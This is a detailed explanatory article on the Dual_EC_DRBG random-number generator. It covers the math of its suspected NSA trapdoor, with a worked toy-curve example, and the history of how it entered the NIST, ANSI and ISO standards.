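# Dual_EC_DRBG: a standardized random-number generator with a suspected backdoor

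## What was Dual_EC_DRBG, and why does predictable randomness break encryption?

Dual_EC_DRBG (the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual EC for short) is an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers for use in encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in June 2006 as one of four generators in a document called SP 800-90. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out that whoever had chosen the algorithm's two constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict all its output. In September 2013, news reports based on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA) indicated that the agency had arranged this. NIST (2014) announced in April 2014 that it had removed the generator from its draft guidance.

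### Seeds and states

An encryption key is a number, and the methods that use it are public, so the protection depends on nobody being able to guess the number. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, too many for any computer to try. But if the software picks its key by a process with only a million possible outcomes, an attacker needs at most a million tries, however good the cipher is.

Anyone who knows a program's fixed instructions can predict what it will do, so the unpredictability has to come from outside the program. The second edition of SP 800-90, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators (Revised)* (Barker and Kelsey, 2007), gives thermal noise and hard-drive seek times as examples of suitable sources. Such noise is scarce and often biased. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the usual remedy, in which the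 computer collects a limited amount of physical randomness, loses some of it in removing the bias, and stretches the rest into as many numbers as its programs need.

The algorithm that does the stretching is a pseudorandom generator, and its starting value is the seed. From the seed the generator computes a first state, a secret number that it keeps in memory. For every block of output it does two things. It replaces the old state with a new one by a fixed function f, and it computes the output from the new state by another fixed function g:

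s₁ = f(s₀), r₁ = g(s₁); s₂ = f(s₁), r₂ = g(s₂); and so on.

Nothing in this process is random once the seed is set, so two computers with the same seed produce the same stream. Anyone who learns the state at any moment can compute all the output that follows, until the software mixes in fresh physical randomness, which cryptographers call reseeding. Barker and Kelsey require Dual EC to reseed only after 2^32 blocks, or about 129 gigabytes of output on the smallest of its curves.

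The function g therefore has to be one-way, meaning that it is easy to compute the output from the state but infeasible to recover the state from the output. The function f should also be one-way, so that an attacker who steals the current state can't work back to earlier states and the keys that came from them.

### Why one stream yields both public and secret numbers

Keys are kept secret, but a good deal of a generator's other output is sent over the network, where anyone can read it. Many protocols make each connection different from the last by using nonces, which are random values used once and sent unencrypted.

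TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, is the most important example for Dual EC. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) describes the opening exchange of TLS 1.2, the current version at the time. The browser sends a 32-byte nonce, of which 28 bytes are random and 4 give the time. The server answers with a nonce of the same form and a session ID, an identifier of up to 32 bytes that many servers also draw from their random-number generator. An eavesdropper can read all of these values.

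Then the two sides agree on a secret. In one variant, the server and the browser each generate a secret random number, exchange values computed from those numbers, and arrive at a shared result that an eavesdropper cannot compute. In an older variant, the browser generates 46 random bytes and sends them encrypted to the server. Either way, both sides derive the session keys from this secret and values already sent unencrypted, so the secret is the only input an eavesdropper lacks.

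On a typical server, a single generator supplies both the nonce and the secret number, often within the same fraction of a second. If an eavesdropper could work out the generator's state from the nonce, she could run the generator forward on her own computer to get the server's secret number, then derive the same keys as the two parties. She would need only a recording of the traffic, and would not have to attack the cipher or send any messages.

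Predictable random numbers can also expose the long-term key a server uses to prove its identity. Some signature schemes (DSA and its elliptic-curve version, ECDSA) use a new secret number for each signature, and Checkoway and colleagues note that knowing just one of these numbers reveals the signing key. Anyone with that key can impersonate the server in later connections.

With a sound generator, none of this happens, and publishing nonces is harmless. The arrangement is safe only if no one can feasibly invert g.

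### Points on a curve

Dual EC uses elliptic curves to define both f and g. Here, an elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y), with x and y whole numbers, that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime p. Working modulo p means keeping only the remainder after division by p. For about half of all x, the equation has no solution for y. For the rest, it has two solutions that differ only in sign, so the x-coordinate determines the point except for the sign of y.

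A formula combines two points on the curve to give a third. Mathematicians call this addition because it obeys the familiar laws of addition. Adding n copies of a point P gives the multiple nP. For example, on the small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, the point P = (5, 1) has multiples 2P = (6, 3), 3P = (10, 6) and 4P = (3, 1). The multiples follow no visible order, and they repeat every 19 steps.

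Computing nP is fast even when n is enormous, because repeated doubling (2P, 4P, 8P and so on) reaches a 256-bit multiple in a few hundred additions. Finding n from P and nP is called the discrete logarithm problem. On the tiny curve, one can try all the multiples. The most common form of Dual EC uses P-256, a curve NIST had already standardized for other uses, which has about 2^256 points. According to Barker and Kelsey, the best known attacks take about the square root of that number of steps, or 2^128, which is infeasible.

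### The algorithm

The designers fixed two points on the curve, P and Q, and printed their coordinates in the standard. The state s is a number of 256 bits. Writing x(·) for the x-coordinate of a point, one step of Dual EC on P-256 runs as follows:

1. Multiply P by the current state and take the x-coordinate as the new state: s ← x(sP).
2. Multiply Q by the new state and take the x-coordinate: r = x(sQ).
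3. Drop the top 16 bits of r and return the other 240 bits, which make 30 bytes.

If the caller wants more than 30 bytes, the generator repeats the step and joins the blocks, discarding any surplus at the end. It is called "dual" because it uses P to update its state and Q to produce the output.

On the tiny curve, P is still (5, 1), Q is (7, 6), and the starting state is 4. Then 4P = (3, 1), so the new state is 3, and 3Q = (13, 7), so the output is 13 (nothing is dropped because the numbers are so small). In the next step, 3P = (10, 6) makes the state 10, and 10Q = (9, 1) makes the output 9. An observer sees 13 and then 9, but not the states 3 and 10. To get from 13 to 3, the observer would have to find which multiple of Q has the x-coordinate 13.

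The generator drops the top bits of each x-coordinate to make its output harder to tell from random numbers. Only about half of all possible values of x belong to a point on the curve, so a full x-coordinate would be easy to recognize by testing whether it fits the curve. Barker and Kelsey allow an implementation to drop more than 16 bits, but advise against it because it would be slower. Two larger curves, P-384 and P-521, work the same way and return 46 and 63 bytes per step.

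Software may also feed extra data, such as the time of day, into a request. The generator hashes that data (scrambles it irreversibly to a fixed length) and combines it with the state before the first step. In the second edition of the standard, which NIST issued in March 2007, the generator also updates the state once more at the end of every request.

### The bodies behind the standard

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes cryptographic guidance for federal agencies, and companies worldwide adopt it voluntarily. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps secure the US government's own communications. NIST regularly worked with the NSA because of its expertise, and Barker and Kelsey thank three NSA staff members by name in the front matter of SP 800-90. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a non-profit organization through which US industry agrees on standards.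 ANSI is a member of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), along with the national institutes of 163 other countries by Bernstein and colleagues' count. NIST, ANSI and ISO each published a standard that included Dual EC.

A standard does not oblige anyone to use it, but US agencies could buy a cryptographic product only after it had been validated under FIPS 140-2, the federal rules for such products. An accredited laboratory carries out the tests. For a random-number generator, Barker and Kelsey write, the laboratory feeds in known inputs and checks for the expected outputs. This catches programming errors but cannot detect a weakness in the design, because software that correctly implements a weak design still produces the expected outputs.

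### Three faster rivals

SP 800-90 specified Dual EC alongside three generators built from parts that most encryption software already contains. The amounts of computation below are those Barker and Kelsey list for one block of output.

| Generator | Building block | Main cost per block |
|---|---|---|
| Hash_DRBG | a hash function | 2 hash computations |
| HMAC_DRBG | HMAC, a way of using a hash function with a key | 4 hash computations |
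| CTR_DRBG | a block cipher such as AES | 1 encryption |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | an elliptic curve | 2 point multiplications |

A point multiplication involves hundreds of additions on the curve, each with several multiplications of 256-bit numbers, so it takes far more computation than a hash or an encryption. Published estimates of the gap vary by a factor of ten or more. Barker and Kelsey say only that Dual EC is slower than the others, and mention ways to speed it up. For instance, software can store a table of multiples of P and Q in advance, because the two points never change. Checkoway and colleagues accounted for all known optimizations of this kind and still estimated that Dual EC was about a hundred times slower than the generators that call a hash function or a cipher. Bruce Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, described it as three orders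 of magnitude slower than the other three generators in SP 800-90. Bernstein and colleagues call it "thousands of times slower than alternatives", a broader and less precise comparison. Bernstein and his two coauthors also signed the hundredfold estimate, so the larger figure probably reflects unoptimized code or faster competitors, not a disagreement about the arithmetic.

How much this slowness matters depends on the use. A TLS server that draws a 32-byte session ID, 28 bytes for its nonce and a 32-byte secret needs 92 bytes, or four blocks. With the extra update per request added in 2007, that takes nine point multiplications if the software requests all the bytes at once, and thirteen if it makes three requests. The delay would be noticeable on a busy server but not on a laptop opening one connection. Still, speed was not a reason to choose Dual EC, so its supporters had to point to some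 other advantage.

At a NIST workshop in July 2004, Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC and, as Bernstein and colleagues report, justified its slowness by the "increased assurance" it gave. Barker and Kelsey explain that it was the only one of the four generators whose security related to a hard problem in number theory. Mathematicians had studied the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves for years without finding a fast solution, and widely used signature and key-exchange schemes already relied on its difficulty. There is less basis for confidence in a hash function, and Barker and Kelsey admit that it is difficult to relate what Hash_DRBG needs from its hash function to the properties cryptographers usually study. They also wanted more than one family of generators available, so that users could switch if a new attack affected one of them.

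The advantage was smaller than it sounds. By Barker and Kelsey's own account, CTR_DRBG had a comparable argument in its favour, since any attack on it would amount to an attack on the underlying cipher, within certain limits on the amount of output. A product that encrypts its data with AES already depends on AES being secure, so a generator built on AES adds no new assumption, while Dual EC adds one unless the product already relies on elliptic curves. SP 800-90 also contained no proof that predicting Dual EC's output is as hard as solving the discrete logarithm problem.

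Barker and Kelsey wrote that an adversary could not get from an output to the state behind it without solving the discrete logarithm problem for the curve. They did not state that this is true only if the adversary doesn't already know the logarithm relating P and Q. It may hold for someone who has only seen the published points, but not for someone who made one point by multiplying the other by a number they chose, because that number is the logarithm.

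## How could whoever chose the two constants predict the output?

Anyone who knows the number d for which P = dQ can use a single output of Dual EC to compute the generator's next state and every later output until the software reseeds. The method comes from *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, the slides for Shumow and Ferguson's August 2007 talk, and uses only the point arithmetic introduced above.

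### From an output to the next state

Suppose for now that the generator drops no bits. From its current state s, it outputs x(sQ) and then moves to the next state, x(sP). The attacker sees x(sQ) and wants to find x(sP).

1. Before the standard appears, the designer picks a secret number d and publishes Q together with P = dQ.
2. Years later, the attacker (the designer, or someone who got d from the designer) sees an output r in somebody's nonce.
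3. She puts r into the curve equation as x and solves for y, which is a fast calculation. Now she has the point R = sQ, except that she may have the wrong sign for y.
4. She multiplies R by d. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
5. The x-coordinate of sP is the next state.

She never learns s, the state that produced the output, and doesn't need it. The wrong sign in step 3 doesn't affect the attack, because it only flips the sign of y in the result, and the generator uses only x. The attack predicts only later outputs, so she has to see an output that the generator produced before the secret she wants.

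In the published standard, P was the usual starting point of the P-256 curve, which NIST had fixed earlier. A designer who wanted to know d would therefore have had to derive Q from P. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, a page on a website that Bernstein and his coauthors run, explains how. The designer picks a number e, publishes Q = eP, and computes d as the inverse of e, the number for which de leaves remainder 1 when divided by the number of points. This takes a computer a fraction of a second, so it makes no difference which point came first.

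### A worked example

This example uses the small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 again. Its 19 points include a "point at infinity" that acts as zero. This time Q is (5, 1) and the designer chooses d = 6, so P = 6Q = (16, 13). The table gives the x-coordinate of every multiple of Q. The multiples nQ and (19 − n)Q share a column because they differ only in the sign of y.

| n | 1, 18 | 2, 17 | 3, 16 | 4, 15 | 5, 14 | 6, 13 | 7, 12 | 8, 11 | 9, 10 |
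|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(nQ) | 5 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

If the first state is 3, the generator runs like this:

| State s | Output x(sQ) | Next state x(sP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 13 | 16 | 6 |

The attacker sees only the output 10. She computes 10³ + 2·10 + 2 = 1022, which leaves remainder 2 on division by 17, and looks for a number whose square also leaves 2. She finds 6, since 36 = 2·17 + 2, so her point is (10, 6). Multiplying this point by 6 gives (5, 16), so the next state is 5. She then computes 5Q = (9, 16) and knows the next output will be 9 before the generator produces it. If she had used the other root, 11, she would have started from (10, 11) and reached (5, 1), which has the same x-coordinate.

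Someone who doesn't know d would have to work out that (10, 6) is 3Q. In this small example they can look it up in the table, but for P-256 the table would need about 2^256 entries.

### The missing 16 bits

The generator drops the top 16 bits of each x-coordinate, so the attacker tries all 2^16 = 65,536 possible values for them. For each one, she checks whether the curve has a point with the resulting x-coordinate. About half fail, which leaves about 2^15, or 32,768. Each remaining x-coordinate belongs to two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), but both lead to the same next state, so she keeps only one of them.

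She then multiplies each remaining point by d and takes the x-coordinate of the result as a possible next state. She computes the output that this state would produce and compares it with the next bytes she has seen. Each candidate takes two point multiplications, for a total of about 65,000 in the worst case. Project Bullrun estimates half as many on average, because she can stop at the first match. A TLS server that uses Dual EC does roughly ten to twenty point multiplications per connection just to generate random numbers, depending on the software, so the whole search takes about as many multiplications as several thousand connections.

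The small curve can also show the sifting. Its x-coordinates have up to five binary digits. If the generator dropped the top two, the outputs 10, 9, 16 and 16 would appear as 2, 1, 0 and 0. An attacker who starts from the first 0 has to consider x = 0, 8 and 16. No point has x = 8, so she rules it out. From x = 0 she gets the point (0, 6), multiplies it by 6 to get (3, 1), and predicts an output of 10, which would appear as 2. From x = 16 she gets (16, 13), then (6, 14), and predicts an output of 16, which would appear as 0. The next output appears as 0, so the state must be 6.

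To test the attack at full size, Shumow and Ferguson used P-256, chose their own secret number, and replaced the standard's Q with a point made from it. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state, with 30 bytes for the first block and 2 to check the candidates. A rough count suggests this was partly luck. Each of some 32,768 wrong candidates has one chance in 65,536 of matching two further bytes, so in about two attempts out of five at least one wrong candidate should match. Checking two more bytes reduces that risk to less than one in 100,000 without making the attack harder.

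The attacker's work depends almost entirely on how many bits are missing, since each additional missing bit doubles the number of candidates. Shumow and Ferguson therefore suggested dropping about half the x-coordinate. With 128 bits missing, the attacker would face about 2^127 candidates, and d would be useless to her. SP 800-90 already permitted this, though the generator would then produce 16 bytes per step instead of 30. They also suggested generating a new random Q for each instance of the generator. That would have removed the common secret, but SP 800-90 required products that needed FIPS 140-2 validation to use the points printed in the standard.

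### A number that must exist

Outsiders can be certain that d exists. The number of points on P-256 is prime, and in a group of prime size the multiples of any nonzero point include every point in the group. P is therefore a multiple of Q, no matter who chose the two points or how. In the first section's small example, P was (5, 1) and Q was (7, 6). Nobody chose those points to create a backdoor, but P still equals 17Q.

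The coordinates of P and Q don't show whether anyone knows d. A designer could have multiplied P by a random number to get Q, or could have drawn a random x-coordinate and solved for y. Both procedures can produce any point on the curve with practically the same probability, so Q doesn't reveal which one was used. Even the first procedure leaves no secret behind if the designer deletes the number. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse NIST of planting a backdoor, and said only that they did not know whether the algorithm's designer had the number.

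If someone published d, anyone could verify it by multiplying Q by d and checking that the result was P. But once the points have been chosen, nobody can prove that no copy of d exists. A designer can only choose the points in a way that makes it implausible that anyone knows d, for example by using verifiably random constants.

Anyone else would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem on P-256 to find d. The same problem protects ordinary elliptic-curve keys, but breaking one of those keys exposes only one user's traffic. Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that the security of Dual EC depends on a single instance of the problem. The printed P and Q were the same for every user of the P-256 version, so one solution would work against all of them.

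Only whoever held d could use the trapdoor, for as long as d stayed secret. Another intelligence service could know about the trapdoor and read the standard and all of the software, but it would still have to steal d to predict the output. If it did, it would have the same access as the original holder.

### Kleptography

The general idea is a decade older than Dual EC's standardization. At the Crypto conference in 1996, Adam Young and Moti Yung described how a manufacturer could build a cryptographic device that leaks its users' keys only to the manufacturer. *Kleptography* (Young and Yung, 1997) named the subject and extended the idea to systems based on discrete logarithms, including Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

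Young and Yung improved on a cruder kind of sabotage, in which a manufacturer writes a fixed seed for the random-number generator into the device's code and so knows every key in advance. As Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography* explains, anyone who took the code apart would find the seed and could compute the same keys. Young and Yung's design instead puts the attacker's public key in the device and keeps the matching private key out of it. No efficient test of the device's behaviour can then reveal a departure from its public specification. Someone who opens the device may find the mechanism but cannot use it without the private key. Young and Yung called such a mechanism a SETUP, for "secretly embedded trapdoor with universal protection".

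Dual EC fits this pattern closely. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, one party has a private number d and publishes dQ, and the other picks a number s and sends sQ. Both can then compute dsQ, the first by multiplying sQ by d and the second by multiplying dQ by s, but an eavesdropper who sees only dQ and sQ cannot. One step of Dual EC is the same exchange with P in place of dQ. The user's computer outputs sQ (less 16 bits) and derives its next state from sP. This amounts to a key exchange with whoever holds d, and it can happen without the user's knowledge.

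Young and Yung were concerned with black boxes, devices whose owners could not look inside, whereas the trapdoor in Dual EC is in the specification itself. A software company that implemented the standard faithfully would install the trapdoor without doing anything wrong, and an auditor who compared the code with the standard would find no discrepancy. But anyone who studies the algebra in a public standard can notice the trapdoor, so this one could not stay undetected as a SETUP in sealed hardware might.

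### What the security proof requires

Cryptographers outside NIST supplied the security proof that SP 800-90 lacked, with conditions. Brown (2006), in *Conjectured Security of the ANSI-NIST Elliptic Curve RNG*, gave a first version. Brown and Gjøsteen, in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator*, developed it further. They proved that no efficient test can tell the output from truly random bits, provided that Q is a random point chosen independently of P and that three conjectures hold:

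- **Decisional Diffie–Hellman.** Given the points qP and rP, no efficient method can tell the point qrP from a random point.
- **The x-logarithm problem.** No efficient method can tell a random multiple of P from a multiple xP in which x is itself the x-coordinate of a random point on the curve.
- **The truncated point problem.** No efficient method can tell the x-coordinate of a random point, after the generator has dropped its top bits, from a random string of the same length.

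Q can be written as qP, where q is random and unknown. From a random state s, the generator computes sP for its next state and sQ = q(sP) for its output. By the first conjecture, an observer cannot tell sP and sQ from two unrelated random points. The next state, x(sP), is not quite a random number, because only about half of all numbers are x-coordinates of points on the curve. By the second conjecture, multiplying by it still gives points that look random, so the same reasoning applies to every later step, and all the output points look random. The third conjecture is needed to extend this result to the bits the generator returns.

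The three conjectures do not deserve equal confidence. Cryptographers widely accept the first for the NIST curves, but the second was new. Brown and Gjøsteen could derive a harder variant of the second from the first, but only loosely. A method that solved the variant with an advantage of 2^-40 over guessing would yield a method against Diffie–Hellman with an advantage of only about 2^-80, too small to contradict accepted beliefs about Diffie–Hellman. They also warned that the x-logarithm problem might be easy even if the discrete logarithm problem was hard. The proof therefore depends on more than the "hard problem in number theory" that Barker and Kelsey had said distinguished Dual EC.

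The third conjecture is false for the generator as NIST specified it. A tester can take a 240-bit block, try all 65,536 ways of restoring the missing bits, and count how many give a point on the curve. Blocks with above-average counts are slightly more likely to come from Dual EC. Brown and Gjøsteen estimated that when the generator drops k bits, the tester's best possible advantage is 1/√(2π·2^k), which for k = 16 is about 1/641, and their experiments agreed. They considered this harmless for nonces and keys but not for a stream cipher, which hides a message by combining it directly with the generator's output. Dropping more bits would have repaired the proof and also disabled the backdoor. By the same formula, dropping 128 bits would shrink the advantage to about 2^-65.

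The condition on Q is independent of how many bits the generator drops. Brown and Gjøsteen wrote that the proof "makes essential use of Q being random". They explained that an adversary who knows a d with dQ = P can compute the generator's next state from an output point. In that case the generator is insecure even if all three conjectures are true. To rely on the theorem, a user had to know how the designers chose Q, which SP 800-90 did not explain.

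### Additional input, and the change of March 2007

The attack described so far assumes that software supplies no additional input, the extra data (the time, a counter or fresh randomness) that it may send with a request. If software does supply this input, the generator combines the state with h, the hash of that data, using XOR (written ⊕), which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. In the June 2006 first edition of the standard, this could stop the attack even if the attacker knew the input. The second edition removed this obstacle by adding an extra update at the end of each request.

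For a request of up to 30 bytes, the two versions run as follows.

| | June 2006 | March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Mix in the input | t = s ⊕ h | t = s ⊕ h |
| Update the state | s ← x(tP) | s ← x(tP) |
| Produce the output | x(sQ), less 16 bits | x(sQ), less 16 bits |
| Update again | (no such step) | s ← x(sP) |

In the 2006 version, the attacker recovers sQ from the output and multiplies it by d to get sP. But the generator still holds s, and at the next request it will compute (s ⊕ h)P. She knows h and sP, but has no evident way to compute (s ⊕ h)P from them. If the generator used ordinary addition instead of XOR, she could compute (s + h)P as sP + hP. But XOR, unlike addition, never carries. If s is 3 (binary 011) and h is 6 (110), for example, the sum is 9 but the XOR is 5 (101). To correct for the missing carries, she would have to know which digits of s are 1 in the places where h has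 a 1, and a typical 256-bit hash has about 128 such places. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* notes that the guessing becomes much easier when h has unusually many or few ones, but that would take luck or control over the input.

In the 2007 version, the generator replaces s with x(sP) before the request ends, and the attacker can compute x(sP). She therefore knows the state when the next request comes and can XOR it with h as the generator does. To get h, she has to guess the input. If the input contains enough fresh randomness, she cannot continue in either version, but if it is a time or a counter, she may have only a modest number of possibilities to try.

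Additional input did not always protect the 2006 version. The generator mixes the input in only at the start of a request, so a request for more than 30 bytes produces its second block by the plain rule. Bernstein and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees this longer output can use the first block to compute the state that produced the second. Once she has that state, later inputs are an obstacle only if she can't guess them. The extra step therefore mattered for software that supplied guessable input and revealed no more than 30 bytes per request. None of the attacks that Checkoway and colleagues later carried out on TLS software depended on it, although the attack on one library would have if the library had not requested 32 bytes at a time for its session IDs. Where software supplies no additional input, the extra step makes the attack slightly slower.

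Elaine Barker announced NIST's revision in an email of 12 March 2007, which Bellovin (2007) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list as *Fw: Revisions to NIST Special Publications*. She wrote that the step had been "inadvertently omitted" and that the generator needed it for backtracking resistance, which means that an attacker who steals the current state cannot work out earlier outputs. The list of revisions in SP 800-90 gives the same reason, which is unrelated to d.

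The defect was real but small. After a request, the 2006 generator kept the same s it had just used to compute its output, so an attacker who obtained s could recompute that last block, which might have been used as a key. The attacker could not recover earlier blocks, because the update function is one-way. The final update fixes the defect by overwriting s. The revision was still carelessly edited. Its text continued to describe backtracking resistance as "inherent in the algorithm", and Project Bullrun's *Description of Dual EC* notes that NIST never redrew its diagram to show the new step.

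The critics accept that the step does what NIST said it would, but argue that the problem hardly justified it and that a better repair was available. Project Bullrun doubts that a thief could often read a generator's state without also reaching the long-term keys on the same machine. An application could protect its last block by generating one more and discarding it. The self-tests required for federal validation also made software keep the generator's previous state in memory, which would undo the protection. The critics' proposed repair is for the generator to produce its output first, then mix in the additional input, and then update the state. This gives full backtracking resistance with two point multiplications for a one-block request, where the 2007 version needs three, and the XOR still blocks the attacker.

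Their alternative has a drawback that they do not discuss. Input supplied with a request would affect only the outputs of later requests, so fresh randomness could not protect the key the software had just requested. The obvious fix is to mix in the input first, then produce the output, and then update the state. This order also takes two multiplications and gives backtracking resistance. But each request would again end with a number that the holder of d can compute, so the backdoor would work. An editor who knew nothing of d and only wanted to protect the last block could therefore have restored the attack by accident, which makes the effect of the change weaker evidence of its purpose.

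Nobody publicly remarked on the change's effect until 2014. In January of that year, Tanja Lange noticed that the two editions differed. Matthew Green and Stephen Checkoway had already seen that the extra step mattered to the attack, but did not know that NIST had added it later. Project Bullrun leaves open whether anyone intended the effect. It offers a theory that the NSA's original design had no additional input, that NIST added it to match the other generators without knowing of the backdoor, and that the NSA then persuaded NIST to insert the step that undid the damage to the backdoor. The theory fits the sequence of events but is a conjecture. Barker's word "omitted" implies that the step was in the design before June 2006, and a draft from before then containing the step would be strong evidence against the theory.

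## How did the generator become an American and international standard?

Dual EC entered the standards through X9, an ANSI-accredited committee of the American financial industry that writes standards for banks. Around 1998, one of X9's working groups began X9.82, a standard for random-number generation. ISO and NIST both took their text from X9's drafts and published their standards before X9 did.

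| Body | Standard | Dual EC in a draft by | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | ISO 18031 | 2003 | 2005 |
| NIST | SP 800-90 | December 2005 | June 2006 |
| X9 (ANSI) | X9.82, Part 3 | 2003 | 2007 |

John Kelsey, the NIST cryptographer who co-wrote SP 800-90, joined the X9 project in 2003. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, his slides for a December 2013 talk, he recalled that the work made very little progress early on. It eventually became mainly a US government effort by NIST and the NSA, with some help from CSE, Canada's signals-intelligence agency.

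*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes the minutes of a briefing by Kelsey and his co-author, Elaine Barker. According to the minutes, NIST supplied the editor for the part of X9.82 that covered the generators, and the editor's job was to include members' contributions as the group directed. The NSA contributed Dual EC and Hash_DRBG, while NIST contributed HMAC_DRBG and CTR_DRBG and concentrated on the generators built from hash functions and ciphers. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the affair for the committee, added that NIST had no experts in elliptic curves on its staff at the time. NIST therefore depended on the NSA to assess the NSA's own design.

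The law also required NIST to consult the NSA. Under a 1989 memorandum between the agencies, a joint working group reviewed NIST's planned security techniques before publication. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until the disagreement was resolved. Felten noted that the agencies might have read this as giving the NSA a veto, but he did not report that the NSA had used the procedure for Dual EC.

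### The American replacement for ISO's draft

By the summer of 2003, a joint subcommittee of ISO and its sister organization for electrical standards was well into writing its own standard, and the draft did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it. The 24 countries sent more than 150 comments, most of them minor. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of changing "Any secure hash" to "Any secure hash function".

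Only the United States objected to the whole document. It called the draft too shallow and described X9.82 as "much further developed". It proposed that ISO work from an attached 153-page replacement, an early version of X9.82 in ISO's format. The attachment fully described Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later printed for all three curves. The United States acknowledged that X9 had not yet approved this text and promised to pass on later changes. Two years later, ISO published its standard, which included Dual EC.

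The claim that X9.82 was further along is hard to reconcile with Kelsey's (2015) recollection in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that the X9 process had "dragged on for years with little progress" and "finally got going around 2003". X9 then took another four years to approve its own text. Still, the American draft may well have covered more than ISO's, which was the comment's main argument.

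Bernstein and colleagues call the episode a "rather blunt takeover". They presume that the NSA was referring to it as "a challenge in finesse", a phrase the *New York Times* quoted in 2013 from a classified memo about the agency's dealings with the international group. The comment itself doesn't establish that the NSA was behind it. Project Bullrun's *Downloads* (2015) page includes the one-page comment but omits the longer attachment for copyright reasons, so readers there must rely on Bernstein and colleagues' description of it.

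In slides for a 2004 NIST workshop, Miles Smid wrote "See Debby Wallner" beside a line about submitting X9.82 concepts to ISO. Wallner was an NSA employee. Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) cautions that this does not imply that the NSA wrote Dual EC, and that it is unclear whether the ANSI and ISO committees knew where the design came from. The United States also had an ordinary reason to want a single text, since companies would otherwise have had to follow different standards at home and abroad.

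### "Do you know where Q comes from?"

Few outsiders could follow the work at X9, which did not publish its documents. For the workshop in July 2004, NIST got special permission from ANSI to post the June draft of X9.82, which described Dual EC in full, and took it down afterwards. Wallner and two other NSA employees, Mike Boyle and Paul Timmel, were on the agenda, but Don Johnson of Entrust presented Dual EC. None of the workshop documents named the designer of Dual EC.

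On 27 October 2004, Kelsey sent Johnson an email with the subject "Minding our Ps and Qs in Dual_EC" and asked where Q came from. Johnson answered within half an hour. He wrote that P was G, the usual starting point of the curve, and that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". That describes Q = eP, where e is the private key. Anyone who kept e could predict the generator's output.

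He added that Q could also be generated "like a(nother) canonical G", meaning by a procedure that others could check. "NSA kyboshed this idea," he wrote, "and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it." He mentioned this in case Kelsey was thinking of raising the idea. Kelsey forwarded the exchange to a colleague at NIST the same day.

Johnson's description of Q is weaker evidence than it first appears, because any Q is a multiple of P and so "in essence" a public key for some private key, even if nobody has ever known that key. But he contrasted it with a Q generated by an open procedure, which suggests that the NSA had not used one. According to Johnson, the agency had also refused to use one by October 2004, and at least one SP 800-90 author knew of the refusal twenty months before NIST published the document.

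Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for silencing Johnson. One possible reason is that the NSA treated the origin of its points as classified, as it later told the standards group. But that would not explain why the agency rejected a public procedure that needed no secrets. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he "didn't catch why this was significant then".

The emails became public in 2014 after two freedom-of-information requests, one from Matthew Stoller and Representative Alan Grayson and the other from Andrew Crocker and Nate Cardozo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. NIST (2016) has since posted the emails, presentations and committee notes on X9.82 and SP 800-90 that it collected in response to such requests.

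### Permission to choose other points

In 2005, Niels Ferguson told the X9 group that whoever chose P and Q could have a trapdoor. Kelsey wrote that the obvious response would have been to generate new points in a verifiably random way and make them the standard ones. The group could have produced each point by running a published starting value through a hash function, so that anyone could repeat the calculation. But the threat did not seem real to the group, and at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points. The group therefore kept them and added a way for implementers to generate their own.

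SP 800-90 included the same compromise in an appendix. It allowed other points if they were verifiably random and the software ran an additional self-test, but recommended the printed ones "to avoid using potentially weak points". It did not mention that the printed points might be weak.

Another clause in the appendices removed most of this permission's value by stating that the printed curves and points "shall be used in applications requiring certification under FIPS 140-2". In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement rather than a recommendation. NIST's instructions to the testing laboratories likewise covered only the printed points. A company that generated its own points to protect its customers would therefore lose federal validation for that generator.

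The compromise had little effect. Kelsey wrote that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever used the alternative. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven who also reviewed the case for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, reported that SP 800-90 referred to ANSI's method for generating verifiable points without reproducing it, and that ANSI charged for its standards. He added that implementers had to build the new points into their source code or hardware, so customers would have had to trust the vendor not to plant a trapdoor of its own. Felten pointed out that NIST required software to check alternative points for verifiable randomness but required no such check for the points supplied by the NSA.

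Bernstein and colleagues found the validation clause in the June 2004 draft of X9.82 and noted that the editors left it unchanged when they later added the section allowing alternative points, even though the clause undercut that section. NIST published both in the same document. The timing fits a deliberate effort to keep everyone on the NSA's points, but it also fits an oversight by the editors.

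### The NSA's reasons for keeping its points

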